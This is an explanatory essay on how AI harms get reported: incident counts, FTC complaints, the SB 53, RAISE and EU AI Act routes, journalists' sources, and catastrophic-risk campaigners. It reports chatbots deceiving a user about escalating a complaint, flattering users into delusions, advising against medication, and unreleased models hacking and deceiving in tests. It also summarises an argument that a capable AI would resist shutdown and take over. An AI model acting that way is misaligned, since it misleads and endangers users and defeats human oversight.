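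### What the yearly counts measure

The database's yearly totals are among the most quoted figures on AI harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, add the 149 that an earlier edition of the index gave for 2023. The count therefore rose by 56 per cent and then by 55 per cent. What it measures is roughly

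recorded incidents = harmful events × share that reach a public source × share of those that editors find and accept

A rise in any of the three raises the total. If the number of harmful events had stayed the same and the share reaching a public source had grown from 2.0 to 3.1 per cent, the count would still have risen from 233 to 362. These percentages are invented, but the share probably did grow for chatbots, because press coverage of delusional spirals increased sharply in 2025.

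Even a true rise in harmful events would not show that AI had become more dangerous to use. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024 and harmful events rose by 55 per cent, events per use fell by 22 per cent. Editors also add older cases as they find them, so the totals for past years change.

A second count, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, uses software to collect incidents from news in several languages. It found 435 in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Stanford HAI points out that both counts are rising sharply. But both depend heavily on the news, so a burst of press interest would raise them together, and their agreement is weaker evidence of a real rise in incidents than agreement between independent counts would be.

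The same report includes a survey of businesses, which doesn't depend on the press. The share of organisations that reported any AI incident was 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30 to 50 per cent.

Williams and Scurrell call the totals severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and are legally required to report only serious cases. They are very probably right that the database misses most harm, but this makes the trend harder to interpret, because the count can rise simply because a larger share of incidents is recorded. The individual records are more useful than the totals. For example, a company about to release a chatbot can look up how earlier ones failed.

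### Four government routes

The woman could also complain to a government. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US consumer protection agency. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, regulate the developers of the most powerful models. The right to complain under the European Union's AI Act has applied since August 2026.

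| Route | Who reports | What a report needs | Deadline in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Anyone may | An account of the problem; no proof | None |
| SB 53 | Developers must; anyone may | Four short items about a "critical safety incident" | 15 days for developers, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; none for answering the public |
| RAISE Act | Large developers must | Details of a serious safety incident | 72 hours for developers; none for answering the public |
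| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Any person or organisation may | Grounds to think that someone has broken the act | None for answering |

### Complaints to the FTC

The FTC stores complaints in Consumer Sentinel, a database it shares with other law enforcement agencies. A records request described in Gizmodo's *'This Was Trauma by Simulation'* produced 93 complaints about ChatGPT from about a year. Some were about fake ChatGPT websites or subscriptions that were hard to cancel. One came from a user whose puppy fell ill after the user followed ChatGPT's advice on feeding it.

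Other complaints were about delusions. In March 2025 a mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication, and was telling him that his parents were dangerous. She had been unable to find a phone number for OpenAI. Her complaint became public only through the records request, and the FTC had removed her name, so Gizmodo could not check her story. If her account was accurate, the agency had received an early warning about a month before OpenAI withdrew its most flattering update.

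A user in Pennsylvania asked ChatGPT to save some writing. By this user's account, it replied several times that it had passed the problem to human support staff, was contacting them every hour and had saved everything. None of this was true, so the user spent hours waiting on a complaint channel that the chatbot had invented. A log of the conversation would be strong evidence of those false assurances, but poor evidence for the user's other claim, that ChatGPT had admitted it was programmed to put the brand before its customers. A chatbot has no reliable information about its maker's motives, and it could have made up the admission as easily as it made up the assurances.

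Chatbots may also write the complaints. A complaint from a user in Washington State reports 71 exchanges in 57 minutes, but it ends by describing itself as testimony "from within the system itself", so ChatGPT probably wrote at least part of it. An official who dismissed it for that reason would miss its claim that ChatGPT first assured the user that they were not hallucinating and later took it back, which anyone with the log could check.

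The FTC received 93 complaints of every kind about ChatGPT in a year, while OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when Gizmodo made the complaints public. If only a tenth of them were American, about 49,000 Americans a week would have shown such signs. Officials would be wrong to take a lack of complaints as a sign that a product is safe.

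FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* later counted about 200 complaints about the major AI companies. Some objected to Claude's usage limits or the removal of GPT-4o, and others came from people who had mistaken a cryptocurrency service for Elon Musk's company xAI. An FTC spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency does not respond to each complaint but uses them to decide what to investigate and to spot fraud trends. She did not say whether it was using these complaints to investigate any AI company.

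In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to supply information about their chatbots' effects on children. It used a power meant for broad studies with no specific law enforcement purpose. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025) opens its case for the study with Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT, which had become public 16 days earlier through his parents' lawsuit. The complaints in Consumer Sentinel may also have helped, but the lawsuit drew heavy press coverage and included a chat log that Meador could quote.

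In October 2026 the FTC went further and sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reported that each was more than 50 pages long and asked about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency can use the answers to prepare a lawsuit. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) adds that the subpoenas are part of an investigation that began that summer. They followed incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Ordinary users have no access to unreleased models, so their complaints are unlikely to have been the main cause.

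Organisations can write complaints that are easier to act on. According to 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say*, almost two dozen groups asked the FTC to investigate chatbots on Meta's and Character.AI's services that claimed to be licensed therapists. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and a false claim to hold a licence is easy to check. The woman's report would go into Consumer Sentinel, and she would not get a reply. Her report would be more useful to the FTC if it included any safety promises the company had made.

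### California and New York

California's SB 53 gives the public an official way to report AI incidents. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. Anyone can submit a report confidentially to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) using the form linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

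Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of critical safety incident: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to death or injury, harm from a "catastrophic risk", and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* mentions a fourth kind, involving deceptive techniques by the model, and explains that a catastrophic risk means a single incident likely to kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

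The woman's report would almost certainly fail, because she was not injured and a chatbot that gives terrible advice in an ordinary conversation is not out of its developer's control in the usual sense. Even Adam Raine's death would have been difficult to fit into these categories. Members of the public will also rarely see the events the law does cover, and an outsider can hardly know whether a company was using a model internally. Employees are much better placed to report these events, and the act separately protects them as whistleblowers.

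The act requires the office to review developers' reports but only allows it to review the public's. Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the threat is imminent, they must alert law enforcement within 24 hours, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

Outsiders won't be able to see how well this works. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain the incident reports through records requests. The office can share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. From 2027 it must publish a yearly summary, but McGuireWoods (2025) notes that the information will be anonymised and combined. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Secrecy may make companies more candid, and it does protect people who report something private. It also means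 nobody outside government could discover that the office had ignored fifty similar reports, whereas Gizmodo could do so with the FTC's files.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, fits the woman's case better because it deals with suicidal users, but she would have to file a lawsuit herself, and could do so only after being injured.

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 in most respects, including its focus on catastrophes, but has a shorter deadline. Large developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million. The act gives individuals no right to sue. A user's complaint could start the 72 hours only if it persuaded the company that such an incident had occurred, and a complaint about one conversation involving self-harm would not.

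### The European right to complain

Article 85 of the EU AI Act is much broader. Any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, a body that checks whether products on sale are legal. The complainant doesn't have to be the person harmed, so the sister could write instead. The European Commission's AI Office has the powers of such an authority when the same company built both the chatbot and its underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

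However, a complaint must be about a breach of the act, and the act does not generally forbid chatbots to say harmful things. The closest rules ban AI systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit weaknesses such as a person's age or disability, in ways that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. A long log in which a chatbot repeatedly discouraged a teenager from talking to his parents would be stronger evidence of this than one appalling reply, which would not prove it.

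The authority must take complaints into account and handle them under its own procedures, but the act doesn't set a deadline for replying or specify whether the authority must investigate. European data protection law is stricter. A person who complains that a company has misused her data can go to court if the data protection authority doesn't report on progress within three months. If the chatbot had also revealed private information about the woman, she would have a stronger right to an answer about the privacy breach than about being encouraged to hurt herself.

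The EU sets a lower threshold than California for what companies must report. Developers of the most powerful models must tell the AI Office about serious incidents without undue delay, and a single death, or serious harm to one person's health, can qualify. Because the sister arrived in time, a report to the company probably would not lead to a report to the regulator, though it could have if she had arrived too late.

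### Standard flaw reports and safe harbour

People mostly use these routes after someone has been harmed. Software security has a different tradition, in which a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes the details. Many companies pay for such reports, as Twitter did in its bias contest.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed extending this system to general-purpose AI. Under the proposal, a flaw would be any behaviour that breaks a safety or security policy or has other unwanted effects, whether or not it has hurt anyone. The woman's report would therefore qualify without her having to show an injury, a catastrophe or a breach of the law.

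The first part of the proposal is a standard form for recording which system and version was involved, when the flaw appeared, how to reproduce it, which policy it seems to violate and whom it might affect. These details make a complaint much easier to check, as did the session identifiers that one Claude Code user provided.

The second part is a safe harbour, a promise by the company not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing its models in good faith, as long as they follow agreed rules such as protecting other users' privacy. To confirm the woman's report, an outside tester would have to pose as a suicidal user and see what the chatbot said. That could break terms of use like those OpenAI cited against the Raines, and without a safe harbour the tester could lose access.

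Testers also need to be free to repeat the conversation many times. If a model gives the harmful reply at random and a tester sees none in 50 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. The woman's log would still be good evidence that the model gave the reply once, even if testers could not reproduce it.

The third part is a centre that would pass reports to every company whose models might share the flaw. At present, a user's complaint to OpenAI does not reach Google, even though the test with Allan Brooks's conversation suggested that different companies' models can share a flaw.

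One objection is that malicious users could claim to be researchers. The testing rules are meant to deal with that, and a company could still ban anyone who broke them. But it would have to judge people's intentions from their messages. Companies that invite reports from everyone also receive many worthless ones. The scheme is also voluntary, so a company could accept the woman's form and never answer it.

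The form also suits testers better than someone who has just had a frightening conversation. She may not know which version of the model she was using, especially if the company switches models during a chat, as OpenAI did. The company already has the version, the time and the full exchange, so a report button under each reply could attach them with her permission, and she would only need to describe what happened.

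## Whom journalists quote about AI

The outcome of a lay report about AI often depends on whether a journalist covers it. Editors of the AI Incident Database rank independent reporting above a user's own post, and Character.AI cited news reports when it ended open-ended chat for minors. But researchers who have counted the people quoted in AI stories have found many from technology companies and few ordinary users.

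### The New York Times in early 2024

Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, studied a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024. She recorded where the people mentioned or quoted worked, then closely examined how the articles presented those from outside the commercial technology industry. Of the people quoted, 67 per cent worked in that industry. The other 33 per cent came from government, universities, civil society and elsewhere. In *Selective Perspectives*, Barakat puts the share from civil society organisations at 6 per cent.

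The articles called people from companies "AI experts", but one article described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". They usually presented academics and campaigners as sceptics, and sometimes did not name them. When a court dismissed X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the Times quoted the centre's chief executive on the right to do research, then turned to Elon Musk's other lawsuits.

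Some of these findings are less damning than they sound. Readers may take "outside" to mean that an expert has no stake in the company, which should make the expert more credible. The 67 per cent also doesn't separate people quoted as authorities on AI from people quoted about their own affairs, as when a reporter asks Musk about his lawsuit. Barakat's article doesn't give the number of stories or people she counted, so readers can't work out a margin of error.

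Reporters also rely on powerful people when they cover subjects other than AI. Columbia Journalism Review describes research by the journalist Bette Dam on coverage of the war in Afghanistan. She found that nearly 70 per cent of sources in the New York Times and the Associated Press came from elite circles, mostly in government.

### Industry sources and cautious stories

Industry was already prominent in AI coverage before ChatGPT. *An Industry-Led Debate*, by Brennen and Nielsen, analysed eight months of reporting in six British outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles focused on industry products, initiatives or announcements, according to Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Industry supplied 33 per cent of the sources, almost twice as many as universities did.

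Many of the professors who appeared in news about AI had ties to companies, even though a professor might seem the obvious independent source. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often 114 news outlets had mentioned the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States, up to September 2019. The 16 per cent with industry ties received 64.8 per cent of the mentions, about nine times as many per person as the others. More than half of the 300 were never mentioned. The study found no significant link between how often other academics cited someone and how often the press mentioned them.

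Company press offices may explain part of the gap, but companies also hire academics who are already famous, so some may have had the press attention before they took industry jobs. The study did not establish whether industry ties changed what these academics told reporters.

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined how sources' interests relate to a story's tone, using 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. They counted anyone with a stake in the AI product under discussion as invested, including university researchers developing it. A quarter of the articles cited only invested sources, and 71 per cent of these articles mainly stressed AI's benefits, compared with 12 per cent of articles that cited no invested sources.

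The sources may not have caused that difference, since a reporter writing about a promising product will naturally call its inventors. Reporters could also supply the criticism themselves. In the New York Times, 38 per cent of articles that cited only invested people still stressed costs, compared with 7 per cent in the Wall Street Journal.

Most of this coverage was cautious. It dealt mainly with current, everyday uses of AI, over half of the articles mentioned its shortcomings, and more articles expressed disappointment than hype. These newspapers could quote industry heavily without repeating its grandest promises. Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies that instead found largely positive coverage with an economic focus.

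The articles in this sample predate ChatGPT, but later coverage also went beyond promotion. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis on 300 articles from the same three newspapers, found eight main themes, including misuse, ethics and the environment. Lee and Park's *Framing Generative AI* (2026) found that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal wrote most often about the technology's effects on society and the economy.

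A newspaper can doubt that a chatbot works well without quoting anyone who doesn't want it. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. They found less hype than critics had assumed, but they also found that the newspapers presented AI's spread as inevitable. Magalhães thinks reporters should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance to it.

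### Counting citizens

Vicsek and colleagues report that activists appeared in only eight of their 208 articles, but they give no separate figure for users. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, did count citizens. Eleven trained coders read 1,588 articles published between November 2020 and November 2022 in eight newspapers from Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. For each interpretation of AI in an article, for example as a boost to the economy or a danger that needed regulation, the coders recorded whose it was.

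Journalists themselves supplied 62.6 per cent of the interpretations, people from business 13.4 per cent and scientists 11.5 per cent. Citizens, interest groups and people from the military and the courts together supplied only about 3 per cent, or about 8 per cent if journalists are excluded. The researchers also used software to count named people and organisations that were the subjects of sentences. By this count, citizens made up 5.8 per cent, but the software could not distinguish people who spoke from those the article merely mentioned.

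| Study | Coverage | What the researchers counted | Share from industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six British outlets, eight months | Sources | 33% |
| Zai and colleagues | Eight newspapers, 2020–22 | Interpretations of AI, leaving out journalists' own | 36% |
| Barakat | New York Times, early 2024 | People quoted | 67% |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US newspapers, 2021–22 | Articles citing at least one person from business | 75% |

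These percentages measure different things, so the table doesn't show that industry's share doubled between the British study and Barakat's. The count of citizens also ended just before ChatGPT's release, when few people used chatbots. Citizens' share may have risen since 2025, as reporters began writing about delusional spirals and bereaved families.

Figures from Brazil suggest that the change was not immediate. In *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, Hernandes and Corsi (2024) used software to sort 3,560 articles from July 2023 to February 2024 by topic. The largest topic was AI at work, with 1,089 articles, and another 632 covered new products and how to use them. Only 27 were grouped under students and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings.

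Users may influence more stories than they are quoted in, because a reporter may learn of a fault from a user, confirm it with the company and quote only the company. The review *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026) mentions interviews in which journalists said citizens' complaints occasionally gave them leads but often did not develop into publishable stories.

### Why reporters go back to companies

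Time pressure strongly affects whom journalists quote about AI. Technology journalists told the Reuters Institute that they return to people who reliably give quick, usable quotes, because finding a new source takes effort and may produce nothing. Some have traffic targets, and some reuse quotes from press releases or other outlets, so one appearance in the news leads to several more. Hernandes and Corsi add that specialist reporters are expensive, and that struggling newsrooms assign complex subjects to generalists, who tend to write less critical stories.

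Reporters also need a news peg, an event that makes a story timely. A product launch provides one, along with a demonstration and a spokesperson. A user's gradual dependence on a chatbot usually doesn't. The journalism professor Marisa Porto said in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* that coverage lacks follow-up on questions such as whether a product worked and whether people adopted it. Users could answer those questions better than most, but by then reporters have often moved on to the next launch.

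Companies control access to their executives and unreleased products, so a reporter who covers them every week has a reason to stay on good terms with them, but may never need to speak to a particular user again.

Libel law adds to the imbalance. A newspaper takes almost no legal risk when it quotes a company praising its own chatbot, but the company might sue it for printing a user's false claim that the chatbot harmed her. English law generally treats a newspaper that repeats a libel as if it had made the claim itself. American law gives newspapers more protection, since a prominent company usually has to show that the newspaper knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

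Both countries give substantial protection to fair and accurate reports of court proceedings, so an allegation is safer to print once it is part of a lawsuit. A lawsuit also gives reporters a date and a document. This may be one reason the Raines' complaint against OpenAI received much more coverage than the complaints people had sent to the FTC.

### Anecdote and authority

Zai and colleagues use the term "standing" for having a voice in the media as someone who argues a case, rather than someone whom others discuss. An article can name a user, show her photograph and describe the worst week of her life without giving her standing. The reporter might open with what happened to her, then ask a psychiatrist to interpret it, the company to respond to it and a senator to say what the law should be.

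A reporter can reasonably use one user's experience to show that something happened, but a vivid case is little evidence of how common the problem is. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The New York Times: Professional Makeup Artist* called the newspaper's June 2025 article on chatbot delusions a "testimonial feature" and accused it of distorting reality. The criticism is partly fair for that reason, but chat logs later confirmed that chatbots can encourage the kind of beliefs these users described.

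A lay person who says what should be done is making a different sort of claim from one who describes an experience. A reporter had good reason to quote Megan Garcia on whether parents should have a right to a dead child's messages, but she could learn much less from her experience about how age checks would affect millions of other users. An executive has the same limitation and a financial stake in the answer, yet few readers would find it odd if a reporter asked one how governments should regulate AI. Reporters could ask both and check their answers against independent evidence.

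### Checking a stranger's claim

Reporters at The New York Times had no track record to judge Allan Brooks by, so they worked from his whole conversation with a chatbot instead of excerpts he had picked. A full transcript shows whether the user told the chatbot to play a part and whether it gave better answers elsewhere. Because pasted text is easy to alter, a reporter can also ask to see the conversation in the user's own account, along with any standing instructions and saved memories.

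The main drawback is the time it takes. Reading Brooks's conversation at 250 words a minute would take more than 70 hours. A reporter on a daily deadline would have to search for key passages and might miss others that change their meaning.

The Times also matched its experts to the claims, asking a mathematician about the formulas and a psychiatrist about the signs of mental illness. They could work from the transcript, so their opinions did not depend on Brooks's memory. Helen Toner, who reviewed the chatbot's replies, was not a detached observer of OpenAI, because she had left its board after it tried and failed to remove Sam Altman. Former insiders often know where to look for problems, but readers need to know their history. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, 56 per cent of articles citing former company employees mainly stressed AI's drawbacks, compared with 30 per cent of those citing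 people currently in business.

Journalists who ask the company about a claim can learn facts that no user has. Anthropic, for example, admitted to Fortune that demand was straining its infrastructure. A company can easily answer a general question such as "Has Claude got worse?" with a denial, but a list of dates, exact replies and session identifiers is harder to dismiss. A refusal to comment is weak evidence either way, because companies often follow legal advice to stay silent.

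Reporters sometimes can check very little of what people tell them. Gizmodo could not trace the people who had complained to the FTC about ChatGPT to ask for transcripts. It could still accurately report that they had made the complaints, which is a much smaller claim than saying the events they described took place. Readers could easily miss that difference in an article headlined "This Was Trauma by Simulation".

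## Self-taught theorists and lay campaigners on catastrophic risk

A reporter can check a user's story against the chat log, but no similar record exists for a prediction that AI will kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the person best known for that prediction, has no formal credentials; he left school after the eighth grade and taught himself. In 2000, aged 20, he co-founded the non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hoping to build an AI more intelligent than any person. Within a few years he had decided that such a system would probably be fatal unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals.

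Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, put the argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train a modern AI system until its outputs score well, rather than writing its goals into it. Many different goals could produce the same scores, so a system that behaves well in training may be pursuing a goal they never intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interference, so a system far more capable than people would have reason to take what it needed and stop anyone from switching it off, and nobody would survive to learn from the mistake.

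Much of the dispute is over that last step. If weaker systems show the same faults first, developers get many chances to fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a fix tested on a system too weak to escape may fail on one strong enough to do so.

### Before 2023

Some academics engaged with Yudkowsky early. The economist Robin Hanson debated him at length in 2008, arguing that AI would advance gradually across many firms rather than suddenly in one. That year, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom co-edited a book that included a chapter by Yudkowsky, which a standard AI textbook later cited. Most AI researchers ignored him. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, did address the argument, comparing fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars because he thought the danger was too remote to work on.

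In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who advised donors on where to give, decided against recommending MIRI, partly because he thought developers could build AI as a tool that gives advice and has no goals of its own. He also complained that the institute had few impressive endorsements and considered itself unusually rational without the achievements to support it. By 2016 he had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk. His new organisation, Open Philanthropy, gave MIRI $500,000 that year, although the outside reviewers it had asked to read MIRI's papers were mostly unimpressed. The next year it gave $3.75 million, partly because a machine learning researcher had written a glowing review of a new MIRI paper on reasoning under uncertainty.

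The reviewers sensibly judged people without degrees by reading their work, which let them look for contributory expertise directly rather than for a sign of it. But Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI wrote the paper that won the larger grant, and their good mathematics is little evidence for his forecast.

The people who went on to run AI companies also paid attention to Yudkowsky. In February 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get its early funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Transformer's *Book Review* calls his warnings about AI's power "intoxicating". The founders apparently believed him that AI could become enormously powerful, and built it despite his warnings.

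### Hinton and Bengio

In March 2023 Time published an essay in which Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres that broke the ban. When a reporter raised it at a White House briefing the next day, people in the room laughed. Two months later Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was looking at the matter "very carefully".

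The two texts made different claims, so credentials may not explain the difference in how they were received. The statement said that a risk deserved attention, while the essay said that everyone would die and that governments should be ready to bomb data centres. The essay might have drawn laughter even if a professor had written it.

Hinton's support is better evidence than a follower's would be. He said he had thought such systems were 30 to 50 years away, and changed his mind after seeing what language models could do. He was therefore unlike the guru's followers in Goldman's example. But Hinton has usually put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent, and Yudkowsky is close to certain of it. A 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9, and a 95 per cent chance is odds of 19 to 1. To move from the first to the second takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of

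(19 / 1) ÷ (1 / 9) = 171

Someone who cites Hinton in support of near-certainty is borrowing his authority for a claim he doesn't make.

### Reviewing the book or the man

Several objections in reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would still work if Hinton had written the same words. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing, with "premises that aren't fully explained". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treated the book's conclusion as dependent on unresolved questions. According to the encyclopedia article *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Publishers Weekly thought it a warning "that deserves to be reckoned with" but complained that it presented very few opposing views. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* stated outright that with a claim this large, all that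 matters is whether it is correct.

Other reviewers focused on the authors. Stephen Marche, in The New York Times, compared the book to a Scientology manual and reading it to being shut in a room with irritating students on their first mushroom trip. That may describe the prose fairly, but it doesn't address the argument about training and goals. Adam Becker's review in The Atlantic ran under a headline about "useful idiots", though his main complaint, that the book offered no scientific evidence, doesn't depend on who wrote it.

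Many reviews discussed both Yudkowsky's life and the book itself. Biographical details can help readers understand a book without being offered as a reason to reject it. Transformer's reviewer opened by presenting Yudkowsky's life as a Greek tragedy and called the book a chore to read, but thought it should be a wake-up call. Kraus began with an April Fool's Day post from 2022 in which Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity".

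In *Book Review*, Alexander was franker than most about how odd MIRI can look, describing a group of "weird people", one of whom would not stop wearing a sparkly top hat in public. When he was handing out grants, he had asked MIRI why he should fund it rather than a group with Harvard graduates, or one with Hinton as its spokesman. MIRI answered that it had "moral clarity". That is a respectable reason to fund a campaign, since a campaign needs a clear message, but it is not a reason to believe the message, which can be clear and still be wrong.

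The book also benefited from the status of its endorsers. Its publisher advertised praise from Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and from the actor Stephen Fry. Neither has any special knowledge of how AI systems form goals, so anyone persuaded by their names gave the book a credibility excess.

### Too much belief from his followers

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that many people worried about AI gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight. He pointed to Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to wipe out humanity by default. In 2001, he thought his own small team could build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010.

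This objection is legitimate even though it depends on who wrote the book. It would be unfair to ignore an argument because of its author's old mistakes, but a reader who can't follow the argument and trusts the author instead is relying on his judgment, so she should look at his past judgments. Garfinkel admitted that Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the earliest forecasts. Defenders accused Garfinkel of picking Yudkowsky's failures and leaving out his biggest success, which was to take the dangers of AI seriously two decades before Hinton did.

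Agreement among Yudkowsky's readers can also look like stronger evidence than it is. Thousands of people learned to think about AI from his essays and from LessWrong, the discussion site he founded. A reader's agreement adds evidence beyond Yudkowsky's own testimony only if that reader checked the steps of his arguments.

### Protesters, hunger strikers and a duke

Lay campaigners with the same fears organized public protests. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. The group wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to make them safe and the public has democratic control over them.

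In its most effective protest, in 2025, PauseAI accused Google of breaking a promise, made at a summit in Seoul the year before, to be open about safety testing. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March but did not publish a first safety document for it until weeks later. PauseAI staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office, and 60 British politicians later signed its letter of complaint. It is debatable whether the delay broke the promise, but anyone could compare the dates and see that the protesters had a point without trusting their opinion of superintelligence.

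In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi, who made a podcast about AI safety, began another outside Google DeepMind's office in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi made a more modest demand. He wanted Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing new frontier models if the other leading companies agreed to do the same. Neither company met the strikers' demands.

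A hunger strike is strong evidence of sincerity, since few people would go without food for weeks over a danger they didn't believe in. But it is almost no evidence that the danger is real, because someone who is sincerely mistaken would fast for just as long.

The following month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety put the number of signatories at over 50,000. They included Hinton and Bengio, but much of the press led with Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who had advised the Vatican on AI, also signed.

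The statement's two conditions call for different kinds of speaker, which people who mocked the list of signatories partly missed. Under the statement, scientists judge whether superintelligence can be made safe, and a duke or a friar has nothing to add on that question. But they have as much right as anyone to an opinion on whether the public wants it. Dewey made a similar distinction between the shoemaker, who knows how to fix a shoe, and the wearer, who knows that it hurts. However, people who sign a petition choose themselves, so 50,000 signatures cannot show what the rest of the public wants.

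### When employees signed

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 people who worked for AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that the world lacked the tools "to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

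The main news about the AI employees' statement was who had signed it. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* said the statement differed from earlier letters because its signatories were "not outside critics". The organisers therefore needed to be sure of the names. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, had at first listed people who had not signed it, including the AI scientist Yann LeCun. The institute now describes email checks, spam filters and a human review for its published signatures, but these establish only that a person signed. The organisers of the employees' statement also needed to confirm where each person worked. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reported 1,273 "verified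 signatories" two days after the launch.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day. Of its 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous, so readers had to take the organisers' word for them. Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The named signatories included several chief scientists, but also a recruiter, a content producer and a public-sector salesperson. A job at an AI company is a credential, but it doesn't guarantee contributory expertise, which people without such a job can also have.

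Most employees did not sign the open letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a count that compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. By that count, about one in ten people at Anthropic had signed, one in thirty at OpenAI and one in fifty at Google DeepMind.

It is hard to tell why an employee didn't sign, since they might disagree with the letter, fear for a promotion or never have seen it. Anthropic's higher share of signatories may reflect who chose to work there. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that many people joined because they admired its safety practices, and such people would be more willing to sign wherever they worked. The higher share therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's staff knew something the others didn't.

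The signatories also disagreed with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but that he preferred having a plan to panicking. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause", as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

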